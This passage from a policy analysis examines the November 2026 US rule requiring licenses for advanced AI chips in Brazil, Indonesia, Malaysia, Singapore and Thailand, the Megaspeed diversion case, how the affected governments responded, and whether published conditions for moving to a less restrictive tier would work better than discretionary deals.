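The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS announced the repeal. BIS kept the license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS also now writes "SI" instead of "AI", following an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, but this does not change which chips need a license.

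Together with the changes BIS made earlier in 2026, the rule leaves roughly five tiers for advanced chips:

| Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Most countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea | No license because of the destination |
| UAE | License needed, except for the UAE government and approved companies |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | License needed, except for companies with US headquarters |
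| Most countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, such as Saudi Arabia | License needed |
| Country Group D:5 and Macau | License needed; presumption of denial for the most capable chips, with case-by-case review of the H200 and weaker chips for China |

The restrictions on Chinese-owned companies and on remote access apply on top of these terms, whatever the country.

The order of the middle rows depends on who is buying. An American company that is not on the UAE's list of approved companies would find it easier to bring chips into Malaysia than into the UAE. An Emirati company such as G42 gets much better terms in the UAE than a Malaysian company gets in Malaysia.

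The rule benefited Poland, although nobody mentioned Poland in the debate about it. BIS has now deleted the worldwide license requirement, which it had previously just not enforced. To restrict Polish buyers again, it would have to write a new rule or add Poland to its list.

This also reversed how countries end up in the most favorable tier. In 2025 BIS listed 18 trusted partners and put every other country in a lower tier. Now a country faces no license requirement unless BIS has restricted it by name or through a country group. Most governments no longer need to qualify for anything, so defined routes matter mainly to the few that are on a list and want to get off it.

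### Getting off the list

The published explanations of the rule describe no way for a country to leave the list. In the rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that the Commerce Secretary can designate additional countries, but it does not mention a power to remove one, a test for removal or a date for reviewing the five. Its press release does not name the five countries. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes includes the exemption for American companies but no procedure for leaving. The full 132-page rule could still contain one, but it would be strange for BIS to leave it out of the summary if it wanted foreign governments to use it.

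BIS wrote the five names into the EAR, so it can remove one by amending the regulations. A government can ask for a removal in a public comment before January 19, but anyone can comment, and the process does not commit BIS to a decision on any country. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, wrote that the rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion.

BIS had published more specific conditions for some sales to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, since January 2026 an exporter that wants to send H200s there has had to show that the sale will not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. These are conditions for a license, and meeting them does not move China to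 another tier. But they show that BIS can set out specific requirements. Malaysia has no comparable list of steps that would end its license requirements entirely.

The rule does describe how a country's position could get worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that Commerce would monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider several penalties:

- restrictions on imports, presumably from the country into the United States;
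- new license requirements for advanced chips;
- a downgrade in the US export control system;
- blacklisting or temporary export bans for the people and companies involved.

The threat extends beyond the five countries, and import restrictions could hurt an exporting country far more than losing access to chips. BIS's summary doesn't define tolerating evasion. A government that ignores smuggling clearly tolerates it, but it is less clear whether one that looks for smuggled chips and fails to find them does too.

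### Megaspeed

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company based in Singapore. In *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, Ang (2026) reported allegations that Megaspeed had funneled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. Johnson's figure of $12 billion covers all of Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia, and only some of those chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its business was lawful.

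At CSIS's estimated price, the alleged $7.5 billion would buy around 300,000 H100s, about six times the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year national cap.

American officials had known about the problem since at least 2024, when they opened an investigation, and they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the time, Alice Huang. The case became a public controversy only on November 8, 2026, when news broke of her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS released its rule eight days later.

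On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, a US blacklist. American companies now need a license to deal with them, which officials are likely to refuse (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). According to ChinaTechNews, three of the seven companies are in Singapore, three are in Malaysia and one is in Thailand, and one of those in Singapore is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

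BIS therefore restricted the countries a week before it blacklisted the companies. It could have blacklisted Megaspeed much earlier without requiring a license from every honest buyer in Singapore. But a blacklist works only on companies that officials have already identified. Smugglers can set up a new company in weeks, while this investigation took about two years to result in a blacklisting. A countrywide license requirement lets officials review unfamiliar buyers before the chips leave, so there is a reasonable case for using both.

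Megaspeed explains the choice of Brazil much less well, since none of the blacklisted companies is there. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticized BIS for never explaining why it had grouped Brazil with four countries in Southeast Asia. It suggested that the most likely reason was the large data center that TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, has planned at the port of Pecém.

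This is only a guess, but the details of the rule make it plausible. TikTok uses a recommender system to choose videos, so its work in Brazil might be exempt from the remote-access control. By listing Brazil, BIS gained some control over chips for a Brazilian operator whether or not that exemption applied. If this was the reason, better Brazilian customs checks would not address the concern, because the chips would stay in Brazil and serve a customer that Washington distrusts.

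### What Singapore and Malaysia had already done

Singapore had been prosecuting suspected chip fraud for well over a year. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed as part of a wider inquiry into possible false declarations by server buyers, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

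Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server supplier Super Micro. The two governments did work together at least once, in the joint inspection of June 2025. But if the ministry is right, US agencies caused part of the delay in Singapore's cases.

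In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit advanced AI chips of American origin. Exporters also had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. In October 2025, Malaysia promised further cooperation on export controls in a trade agreement with the United States. These were real concessions, because Malaysia had reason not to deter investors. It had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

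An important weakness of the permit rule was that it relied on exporters to apply, and smugglers would not. To catch a smuggler, customs officers would need to know which companies had imported chips and check whether the chips were still there. In December 2026, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament that Malaysia had no complete record of the importers. BIS could reasonably have concluded that the rule was less effective in practice than on paper. But BIS did not make that argument in its summary, so Malaysia could not tell whether fixing this weakness would be enough.

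Indonesia had also cooperated. Earlier in 2026 its officials raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. According to Ang, they found unused server racks with the chips missing, which suggests that nobody ever installed them there. The raid supports both sides of the argument about Indonesia, because its government helped when Washington asked, but the missing chips suggest that it had not noticed the problem by itself.

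BIS applied the same terms to all five countries. Singapore, which had brought criminal charges, got no better treatment than Brazil, whose government does not appear to have faced a comparable accusation about smuggling.

### How the five governments responded

None of the five governments refused to comply, and none immediately threatened to turn to Chinese chips. They were more restrained than the European governments that protested the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, perhaps because the Megaspeed case made complaining awkward, or because they hoped to negotiate.

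In a statement on November 16, Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. The next day, its digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said the government would work to make sure legitimate businesses kept "trusted access" to AI infrastructure. She pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still expanding in Singapore.

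Teo did not explain what "trusted access" would involve. It could mean quick licenses for known companies, a list of approved buyers like the UAE's, or Singapore's removal from the rule's list of countries. Her emphasis on legitimate businesses fits the first two better. Either could give Singapore most of what it needs without BIS reversing its judgment about the country.

Thailand's response was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was "prepared" for the rule and did not want to become a hub for moving American goods on to China. She promised to scrutinize companies more closely, especially data centers. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect their operations and investment.

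Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that Brazil's government was also assessing the rule's impact. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warned that the rule could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centers it was trying to attract through an incentive program called Redata.

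Malaysia did the most, and its position developed over several weeks. On November 13, three days before BIS released the rule, the trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips. On November 18, Johari told data-center operators to comply with the rule but asked Washington to clarify it. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he wanted more information about the license requirements and data centers that serve third parties. The ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-center projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

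The next day a deputy minister told parliament that customs and other enforcement agencies would help review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). After the Megaspeed blacklisting, Malaysia ordered the operators of all 117 projects not to host the seven companies, lease them capacity or do any other business with them.

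On December 1, Johari asked the United States for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips into Malaysia. He asked how Washington could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Officials could use the names to track shipments in a public registry and check that the chips had not been sent elsewhere. The new license applications and the reports on American companies should give BIS much of this information, so it could probably help Malaysia with little effort. Sharing the information could expose commercial secrets or warn a suspect, so BIS might have reason to share only part of it.

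On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to Malaysia's cooperation. He told parliament he would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. But he would not agree to conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He had told President Trump this at a meeting in Manila, and had also told Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer.

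BIS's outline of the November rule does not include the condition Anwar described. It mainly covers chips entering Malaysia and who uses them there. Either Anwar was describing the rule loosely or the two governments were negotiating about much more than diversion. If they were, Malaysia could meet every US demand on smuggling and still not know whether BIS would take it off the list. Anwar also raised the matter with the president, the State Department and the trade representative, although BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

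## What the cases show about incentives

Malaysia is trying to satisfy the United States without knowing what would be enough, much as South Korea tried to satisfy Japan in 2020. Governments have strengthened their export controls both with and without a written test to meet, so such a test is clearly not their only reason. A defined route mainly gives a government more confidence that stronger controls will move it to a less restrictive tier.

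| Case | Stated conditions | Who decided | Time taken | Countries promoted | Demotion rule | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5(k), 1980s | Controls comparable to CoCom's | US officials | Benefits came in stages over several years | None fully; five got some benefits | None known | Partial reform |
| Computer tiers, 1996–2001 | None | President and BXA | 120-day wait to leave Tier 3 | Eight individually, then the rest of Tier 2 | President could add countries to Tier 3 without a wait | Little sign of reform to win promotion |
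| India's move to A:5, 2018 | None | BIS | About six months after joining a third regime | India | None; BIS can amend the list | Joined regimes with US support |
| License Exception IEC, 2024 | Equivalent controls on each item | BIS | Eight countries on the first day, six more within three months | 14, for some or all items | BIS can withdraw the exception | Adopted the controls, often before the offer |
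| AUKUS exemption, 2023–24 | Comparable controls and a matching exemption | State Department | 237 days | Australia, Britain | None known | New laws |
| Japan and South Korea, 2019–23 | None agreed; METI named three weaknesses | METI and the cabinet | Almost four years | South Korea (reinstated) | None published | Reform, retaliation, production at home |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Two general criteria for the top tier | BIS | Repeal announced after four months | None | BIS could withdraw the exception | Lobbying |
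| Gulf deals, 2025–26 | None published | Commerce Department | 14 months from framework to promotion | UAE | None published; G42's approval expires in April 2027 | Investment, military help |
| Five-country list, November 2026 | None for leaving | Commerce Secretary | No exits by early December | None | Secretary can add countries | Cooperation, requests for clarity |

The controlling government made the final decision in every case, even under IEC and the AUKUS exemption, which had the clearest tests. Those two also led to decisions within months. Where there was no test, promotion tended to accompany changes such as NATO membership, a defense partnership or a diplomatic settlement, rather than better controls. None of the rules defined what lapse would make a country lose its place.

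The written tests were not the only reason for that speed. The 14 countries that qualified for IEC were already in BIS's most trusted group, and Australia and Britain are among Washington's closest allies. Nobody has tried such a test on a country that Washington distrusts, such as Malaysia.

Incentives also depend on the technology and the period. Simply waiting worked in the 1990s, when BXA kept raising the limits, and again in 2025, when the United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. South Korea could replace Japanese hydrogen fluoride within a few years, but no country outside the United States and China has a realistic prospect of replacing Nvidia that quickly.

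### A government's choice in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows why the chance of promotion matters so much. Suppose a government puts the burden of reforming its export controls at 40, counting new inspectors, lost trade and political trouble, and the value of promotion at 100. It thinks reform would give it a 0.8 chance of promotion under a credible written route, but only a 0.3 chance if the decision is discretionary. Now suppose another country starts selling decent chips, and the extra value of promotion falls to 70.

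| | Written route (0.8) | Discretion (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain when promotion is worth 100 | 80 | 30 |
| After subtracting the cost of reform | 40 | −10 |
| Expected gain when promotion is worth 70 | 56 | 21 |
| After subtracting the cost of reform | 16 | −19 |

The government reforms under the written route and not under discretion, with or without the other supplier. But the better the alternatives get, the more credible a route has to be. Reform is worthwhile only if the chance of promotion is above 40 ÷ 100, or 0.4, when there is no alternative, and above 40 ÷ 70, or about 0.57, when there is one. A government that puts its chance of promotion under a written route at 0.5 would therefore reform if it had no alternative, but not if it had one.

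The example assumes that a country that does nothing has no chance of promotion. That was wrong in 2001, when BXA promoted all of Tier 2 at once. If a country's government thinks it has a 0.3 chance of promotion without reform, a written route adds only 0.5 to that chance, and the net gain from reform falls from 40 to 10.

Promotion changes the calculation, because the government already has the benefit and must decide whether to keep up the work. Say that inspections cost 10 a year and losing the better tier would cost 100. If the government stops inspecting and there is a 0.05 chance that Washington both finds out and punishes it, the expected loss is 5, which is less than the 10 it saves. If the chance is 0.3, the expected loss is 30, and the government is better off continuing. If Washington finds half of all lapses but punishes only one in ten of those, the chance is again 0.05.

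A country's incentive to comply depends on how differently Washington treats countries that comply and countries that lapse. If a compliant country has a 25% chance of demotion, a 30% chance for a country that lapses does little to deter it. The November 2026 rule has this problem because it put Singapore on the list despite Singapore's prosecutions.

Lapses are also hard to detect, as the Megaspeed case showed. The MATCH Act would require US agencies to reimpose controls on an ally that lapsed, but they could do so only if they detected the lapse.

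Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that an international agency certify how each country regulates the most advanced AI, and that countries without a certificate be barred from importing the most advanced chips. The reward for certification is similar to a better tier, but the exporting government would no longer be the only judge of who had earned it. Exporters would still have to refuse sales to countries that failed, including friendly ones that could afford the chips. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to build, so the proposal can inform the design of a route but isn't evidence that one would work.

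### Reform to gain access

South Korea and Malaysia both tightened their controls without any promise of a better tier, so the example's prediction that governments won't reform when tier changes are discretionary is only partly right. *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026) reported that people in Malaysia were still asking for clearer guidance on the license requirements after the November rule came out.

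One explanation is that governments reform to avoid something worse, such as the import restrictions BIS threatened in November. Some also want the reforms for their own reasons, as Latvia did. A government can therefore get others to make some reforms by threatening them, without publishing a test.

A government that does not say what it requires for a less restrictive tier is less likely to get the particular reforms it wants. South Korea could not find out what was still missing, whereas Australia and Britain knew what to aim for because the AUKUS law set out a test. Both countries had begun their reforms before then, so the test probably sped up and shaped the reforms rather than causing them.

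### Bargaining

The UAE has gained more from bargaining than Poland or Switzerland did from lobbying. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reported that the UAE's May 2025 plan included importing 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and put the Saudi agreements at over $80 billion of cross-border AI investment.

Even so, the UAE initially got far fewer chips than announced. G42's first approval, for up to 35,000 chips, was only 7% of the country's planned imports for one year. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because other companies could import chips too, but a government that negotiates for access has to keep negotiating after the deal is announced.

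Few countries could copy the UAE. When decisions are discretionary, a government without the UAE's capital and defense ties probably has a lower chance of bargaining successfully than the 0.3 in the example.

### Harithas's "Third Way"

Governments can also try to depend less on the United States. In early 2025 Barath Harithas of CSIS argued that a group of countries in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle tier might take a "Third Way" and build their own AI systems, from chips to models. These would be worse than the best American ones but good enough for most purposes. He said most people saw only two options for middle-tier countries, climbing to the top tier or drifting toward China.

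Harithas expected this to happen gradually. Governments would first use up their allocations, giving priority to national projects, and might pool computing power with their neighbors. Richer countries would then pay for chips specialized for particular industrial jobs, perhaps based on RISC-V, an open chip design standard that no government can easily restrict. They would also rely more on open models, which anyone can download and run. He worried more about a "slow, deliberate, and accumulative drift away from U.S. control" than about open rebellion.

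In his view, the tiers would hold only while complying cost less than switching, the alternatives were too inefficient even for mid-level work, and China's AI industry developed more slowly than Washington expected.

The forecast was never fairly tested. Harithas thought it more likely than not that the Trump administration would keep and expand the rule, but BIS announced its repeal about three months later. Most middle-tier countries lost their main reason to build alternatives before the caps had harmed them. Later events can still show whether the alternatives he had in mind are becoming available.

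### Chinese chips abroad

Harithas put Huawei's Ascend 910B chip at 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip at the time. Huawei has newer chips now, but it had barely begun to export them by the fall of 2026.

Huawei's most concrete attempt to export its advanced Ascend chips was in Egypt. In August 2026 it bid to build government data centers there with 2,008 Ascend chips, 1,408 of them for training models. Adeli (2026) wrote in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* that a completed deal would be the first known export of Huawei's most advanced Ascend chips. According to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), the bid followed more than a year of failed attempts to sell to customers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, and the whole package was equivalent to only a few hundred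 of Nvidia's best chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let one Egyptian buyer import roughly that much computing power in a year without a license.

*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reported that the State Department responded to Huawei's bid by starting to put together a rival one from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo on September 1 and agreed with President Abdel Fattah al-Sissi to expand cooperation on AI, but *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) credited the United States with the more important deal. Egypt had not made any reforms to get this attention. Governments in a restrictive tier might conclude that a Chinese bid would get a faster response from Washington than improvements to their customs services.

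In June, Huawei was also considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin American data centers, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). Its next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) still put Huawei behind Nvidia's top products.

Supply may be a bigger obstacle than quality. In early December, Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) linked the three companies' new spending plans partly to the tighter limits on renting Nvidia chips abroad. If they buy more Huawei chips, there will be fewer for Egypt or Malaysia. The November rule may therefore have made it harder in the short run for other countries to find an alternative to American chips, although the same orders would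 eventually help pay for Huawei's next factories and designs.

### National computing plans

Most national AI plans still depend on American technology. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a CNAS index which found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to building frontier models independently.

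| Country or bloc | Plan | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Five-gigawatt campus, its own Falcon models | US chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | 2,200 megawatts of data centers through Humain | US technology rules |
| EU | Four to five gigafactories of about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips, expensive electricity |
| India | Models for Indian languages | Foreign capital and chips |
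| Kenya | Data centers on geothermal power | Foreign platforms and hardware |

The countries are mostly making separate arrangements with American suppliers, and the EU has also promised to buy American chips, so none of these cases is the bloc that Harithas described. A data center in Portugal or Saudi Arabia gives the government more control over its data, but the country's tier matters just as much if the data center runs on Nvidia chips.

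The forecast looks better for models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think both build on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. Adapting an open model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, compared with billions for a large data center. Many countries can afford to adapt a model, but they still need chips to run it, so using Chinese software could make a country want a less restrictive tier even more.

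### The order on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 Washington gave other countries a new reason to worry about depending on it, this time involving AI models instead of chips. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

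Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce also treated access to a model over a network as an export, which broke with BIS's earlier advice on remote access. The November rule on renting chips later broke with that advice too.

The order had no country tiers and no published criteria for regaining access. Britain and Japan, which could buy unlimited Nvidia chips, needed the same license as everyone else. On June 26 Commerce exempted a list of trusted organizations from the license requirement for Mythos, citing "significant progress" in its talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the whole order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export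 Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company's commitments had settled the matter, and no reform by a foreign government could have sped it up. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision, according to S&P Global (2026).

French President Emmanuel Macron responded by bargaining and by looking for alternatives. Newsday (2026) reported that at a G7 summit he called the order "strictly nationalist", asked Washington not to keep the best AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. He also explored access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Commerce soon offered a similar arrangement, although American organizations were the first to benefit.

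Other supposed effects are weaker evidence. Three models appeared soon after the order, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the city government of Rio de Janeiro and the Japanese company Sakana, and Graylin and Rosenwasser called them responses to it. Z.ai released its model the next day and Rio a day later. Models take longer than that to build, so the order could have affected the marketing but not the decision to build. The European Commission's plan to support European AI also came before the order. *Trump's AI Kill Switch Rankles G7 Summit* cited the French intelligence agency DGSI's switch from the American company Palantir to a French supplier, but an agency is unlikely to choose a new supplier for such sensitive work in a few days.

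Woodward and Rogoyski compared the episode to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal, which was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Citing Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's research on how governments can use control of a global network to coerce others, they concluded that "coercion invites exit". They seem right that coercion gives countries a motive to build alternatives, but doing so is much harder here. A navigation system can stay useful for many years, while a frontier model soon falls behind and the cost of the next one keeps rising.

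For chip tiers, the order mattered mainly because it made American promises less believable. A government that expects Washington to cut off access without warning will value promotion to a less restrictive tier less, whether it comes through a written route or a private deal. The 18 days probably did limited damage to trust in those promises, but a second order would do more.

### Malaysia's two systems

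Malaysia has recently tried all three responses at once. *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the country was leaning toward Huawei chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give it more control over its data, despite strong American opposition. It was considering the Ascend 910C but had not announced a supplier, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026).

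In late October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and asked him to include American companies in the project. By December 9, Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026).

Malaysia would depend on two foreign suppliers instead of one, which is more modest than a Third Way but does give Anwar something to bargain with. The prospect of a Huawei deal got him a call from the secretary of state, but it did not get Malaysia a better tier. About three weeks after the call, BIS put the country on its list.

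## Arguments for and against written routes

Neither Malaysia's cooperation nor its interest in Huawei has got it off the November list. Supporters of written routes think Washington would get more from such a country by telling it what it must do to be removed. Some opponents want room to bargain, or distrust published tests. Others oppose having the largest clusters abroad, however well a country guards them.

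### Who wants published conditions

In April 2025, Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to consider letting countries with strong data-center security and technology controls move between tiers and buy more chips. It suggested that middle-tier governments could get more chips by signing agreements to prevent smuggling. For countries at high risk of smuggling, it wanted an agreement to be compulsory before they could host a data center with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The government would have to:

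- align its export controls with those of the United States;
- take security measures against smuggling and against remote access from China;
- stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

The proposal was partly a new restriction, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved American cloud company to build a data center of that size under its own authorization.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It wrote that a chip shortage was already holding back American AI developers, and that in the near term there would not be enough chips and power equipment to build both at home and abroad. Chips that don't go to Malaysia can go to data centers that serve Anthropic. But this interest explains the proposed restrictions better than the proposal to let countries move to a less restrictive tier, since those countries would compete for the same chips.

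Barath Harithas of CSIS made a more political argument. He compared the American system to an empire, whose benefits must seem within reach "even to those who will never grasp them", because otherwise it breeds resentment. He recommended "clear graduation requirements" for middle-tier countries and proposed an intermediate tier, which more countries could realistically reach. Taken literally, his argument requires only that countries have hope, and even a route that nobody could complete would give them that for a while. But governments would notice if years passed without a promotion.

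In the podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, called the top tier "a bit too rigid" and wanted Washington to state the conditions for joining. He said officials could previously attach any condition to a chip license in private, so other buyers couldn't learn what they would have to do to get one. Janet Egan agreed that publishing the terms was a big improvement, but she expected movement between the tiers to depend on bilateral talks that would also cover trade. The UAE's promotion in 2026 went much as she expected.

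Some governments have asked for something similar for themselves, but not for a general route. Lithuania's economy minister wanted to know what his country could fix, South Korea asked Japan how it would restore the earlier arrangements, and Malaysia has asked Washington to clarify the November rule. A government that expects to do well in private talks may not want a general route, because its competitors could use it too. The US Congress has gone further by writing tests into the AUKUS law and the MATCH bills, although it chose which countries could take them.

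### Bargaining power

The Carnegie Endowment took a middle position in May 2025. It said Washington should tell middle-tier governments they could reach the top tier by making an attractive offer, but should not specify the reforms required, because "keeping bargaining leverage is a good idea".

The concern is that countries will do no more than a published test requires. If the test requires better customs inspections, a country that would also have cut its ties with Huawei no longer has to. An earlier Carnegie Endowment article, from December 2024, listed other things Washington might want in return for chips, including military bases, votes at the United Nations and an end to joint exercises with China. Publishing such a list would be awkward, and some governments would agree to these things only quietly, as the Swiss did when they limited their strategic exports in the early 1950s.

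One reply is that Washington gains little by saving this bargaining power for later. According to the December 2024 article, it could dwindle as China produces more chips. A vague offer is also a weak incentive. In the invented example in the previous section, reform was worthwhile only if it gave the government more than a 0.4 chance of promotion. A government that has to guess what counts as attractive may well put its chance lower.

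Washington could also publish its conditions on diversion and bargain separately over bases or trade, using leverage other than chips. It would then lose any concessions that the richest and best-connected countries would have made beyond the published conditions. Those concessions could be large for the UAE but are probably close to nothing for Latvia, which has little to offer beyond good export controls. The bargaining argument therefore seems strong for a handful of countries and weak for most others.

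Countries that rely on bargaining also have to worry that views of them will change. In July 2025, Egan named Brazil as one of six priority partners for the United States and recommended a tailored agreement with it. Sixteen months later, BIS put Brazil on its list of countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion.

### Officials' time

The Carnegie Endowment's advice to keep the conditions vague is in tension with its warning, in the same May 2025 article, about replacing the tiers with separate deals. It argued that Washington did not have the staff to handle the dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions that would follow.

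The licensing process is slow even for one large order. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can each review an application and vote to deny it or add conditions. They may ask the company for more information several times. If their staff can't agree, the dispute goes to more senior officials and, in theory, up to the president. Carnegie thought that using this process for the whole world, without a general policy to guide officials, would be "a recipe for exporting nothing at all". Egan made a similar point in the podcast. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had been closely involved in setting the conditions for G42, and a cabinet member can't do that for every deal.

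The backlog Carnegie feared did not happen, mainly because BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement. Officials now deal with a few Gulf states and five newly listed countries, a more manageable number. Carnegie's warning will matter more if the Commerce Secretary keeps adding countries to the list.

A written route would save time on negotiation, since officials would write the conditions once, but much less time on checking whether countries meet them. Promotion also reduces licensing work, though perhaps not by much. According to the Federal Register, BIS expected the UAE's move to A:5 to cut license applications by about 50 a year, saving 25 hours and $950. Those savings cover only the time applicants spend on the forms, and officials can spend far longer on one large chip order. Even so, regular inspections of a country's data centers would probably take more staff time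 than 50 fewer applications would free up.

BIS would therefore need more inspectors whichever approach it chose. Egan cited reports that the agency was chronically underfunded, and Anthropic asked for more funding for it in the comment in which it proposed tier changes. The critics of written tests would be right if BIS published a test without hiring anyone to check the results.

### Passing a test on paper

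Those critics worry that a government can pass the right law and then do little to enforce it. Malaysia's permit rule shows this can happen without bad faith, since the government still had no complete record of chip importers more than a year later.

How serious the problem is depends on what the test measures, and Anthropic's three conditions differ a lot in how easy they are to check. Lawyers can compare two countries' export controls line by line, as BIS did for License Exception Implemented Export Controls. It is harder to tell whether security measures against smuggling work. Officials would need good intelligence to find out whether any company in a country works with the Chinese military, and they might not be able to share that intelligence with the country's government.

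Smuggling is easier to measure if someone knows where the chips are supposed to be. The conditions that the Carnegie Endowment collected in December 2024 included registries of advanced chips and rules requiring data centers to know their customers. With a complete registry, inspectors could pick chips at random and look for them.

Suppose inspectors choose 300 chips from the registry and the country passes if no more than six are missing. Some honest companies will have made mistakes in their records, so a test that allowed no missing chips would fail almost everyone. The chance of passing depends on how many chips are really missing:

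| Share of all registered chips missing | Expected number missing among 300 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | About 97% |
| 3% | 9 | About 20% |
| 5% | 15 | Under 1% |

A country with careless record-keeping would usually pass, and one that had lost a twentieth of its chips would almost always fail. Inspectors would need to look for only 300 chips whether the country had 20,000 or 200,000, because accuracy depends almost entirely on sample size.

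This test can't find chips that nobody registered, so BIS would have to compare the registry with exporters' sales records. It also can't show who is using a chip over a network, so data centers would have to report their large customers, and inspectors would have to check some of the reports.

The objection that countries may comply only on paper is valid for laws and promises, but mostly wrong for chips that officials can count. It also applies to private deals. The US government has not published the security conditions it set for G42 and Humain, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies meet them in practice or only on paper.

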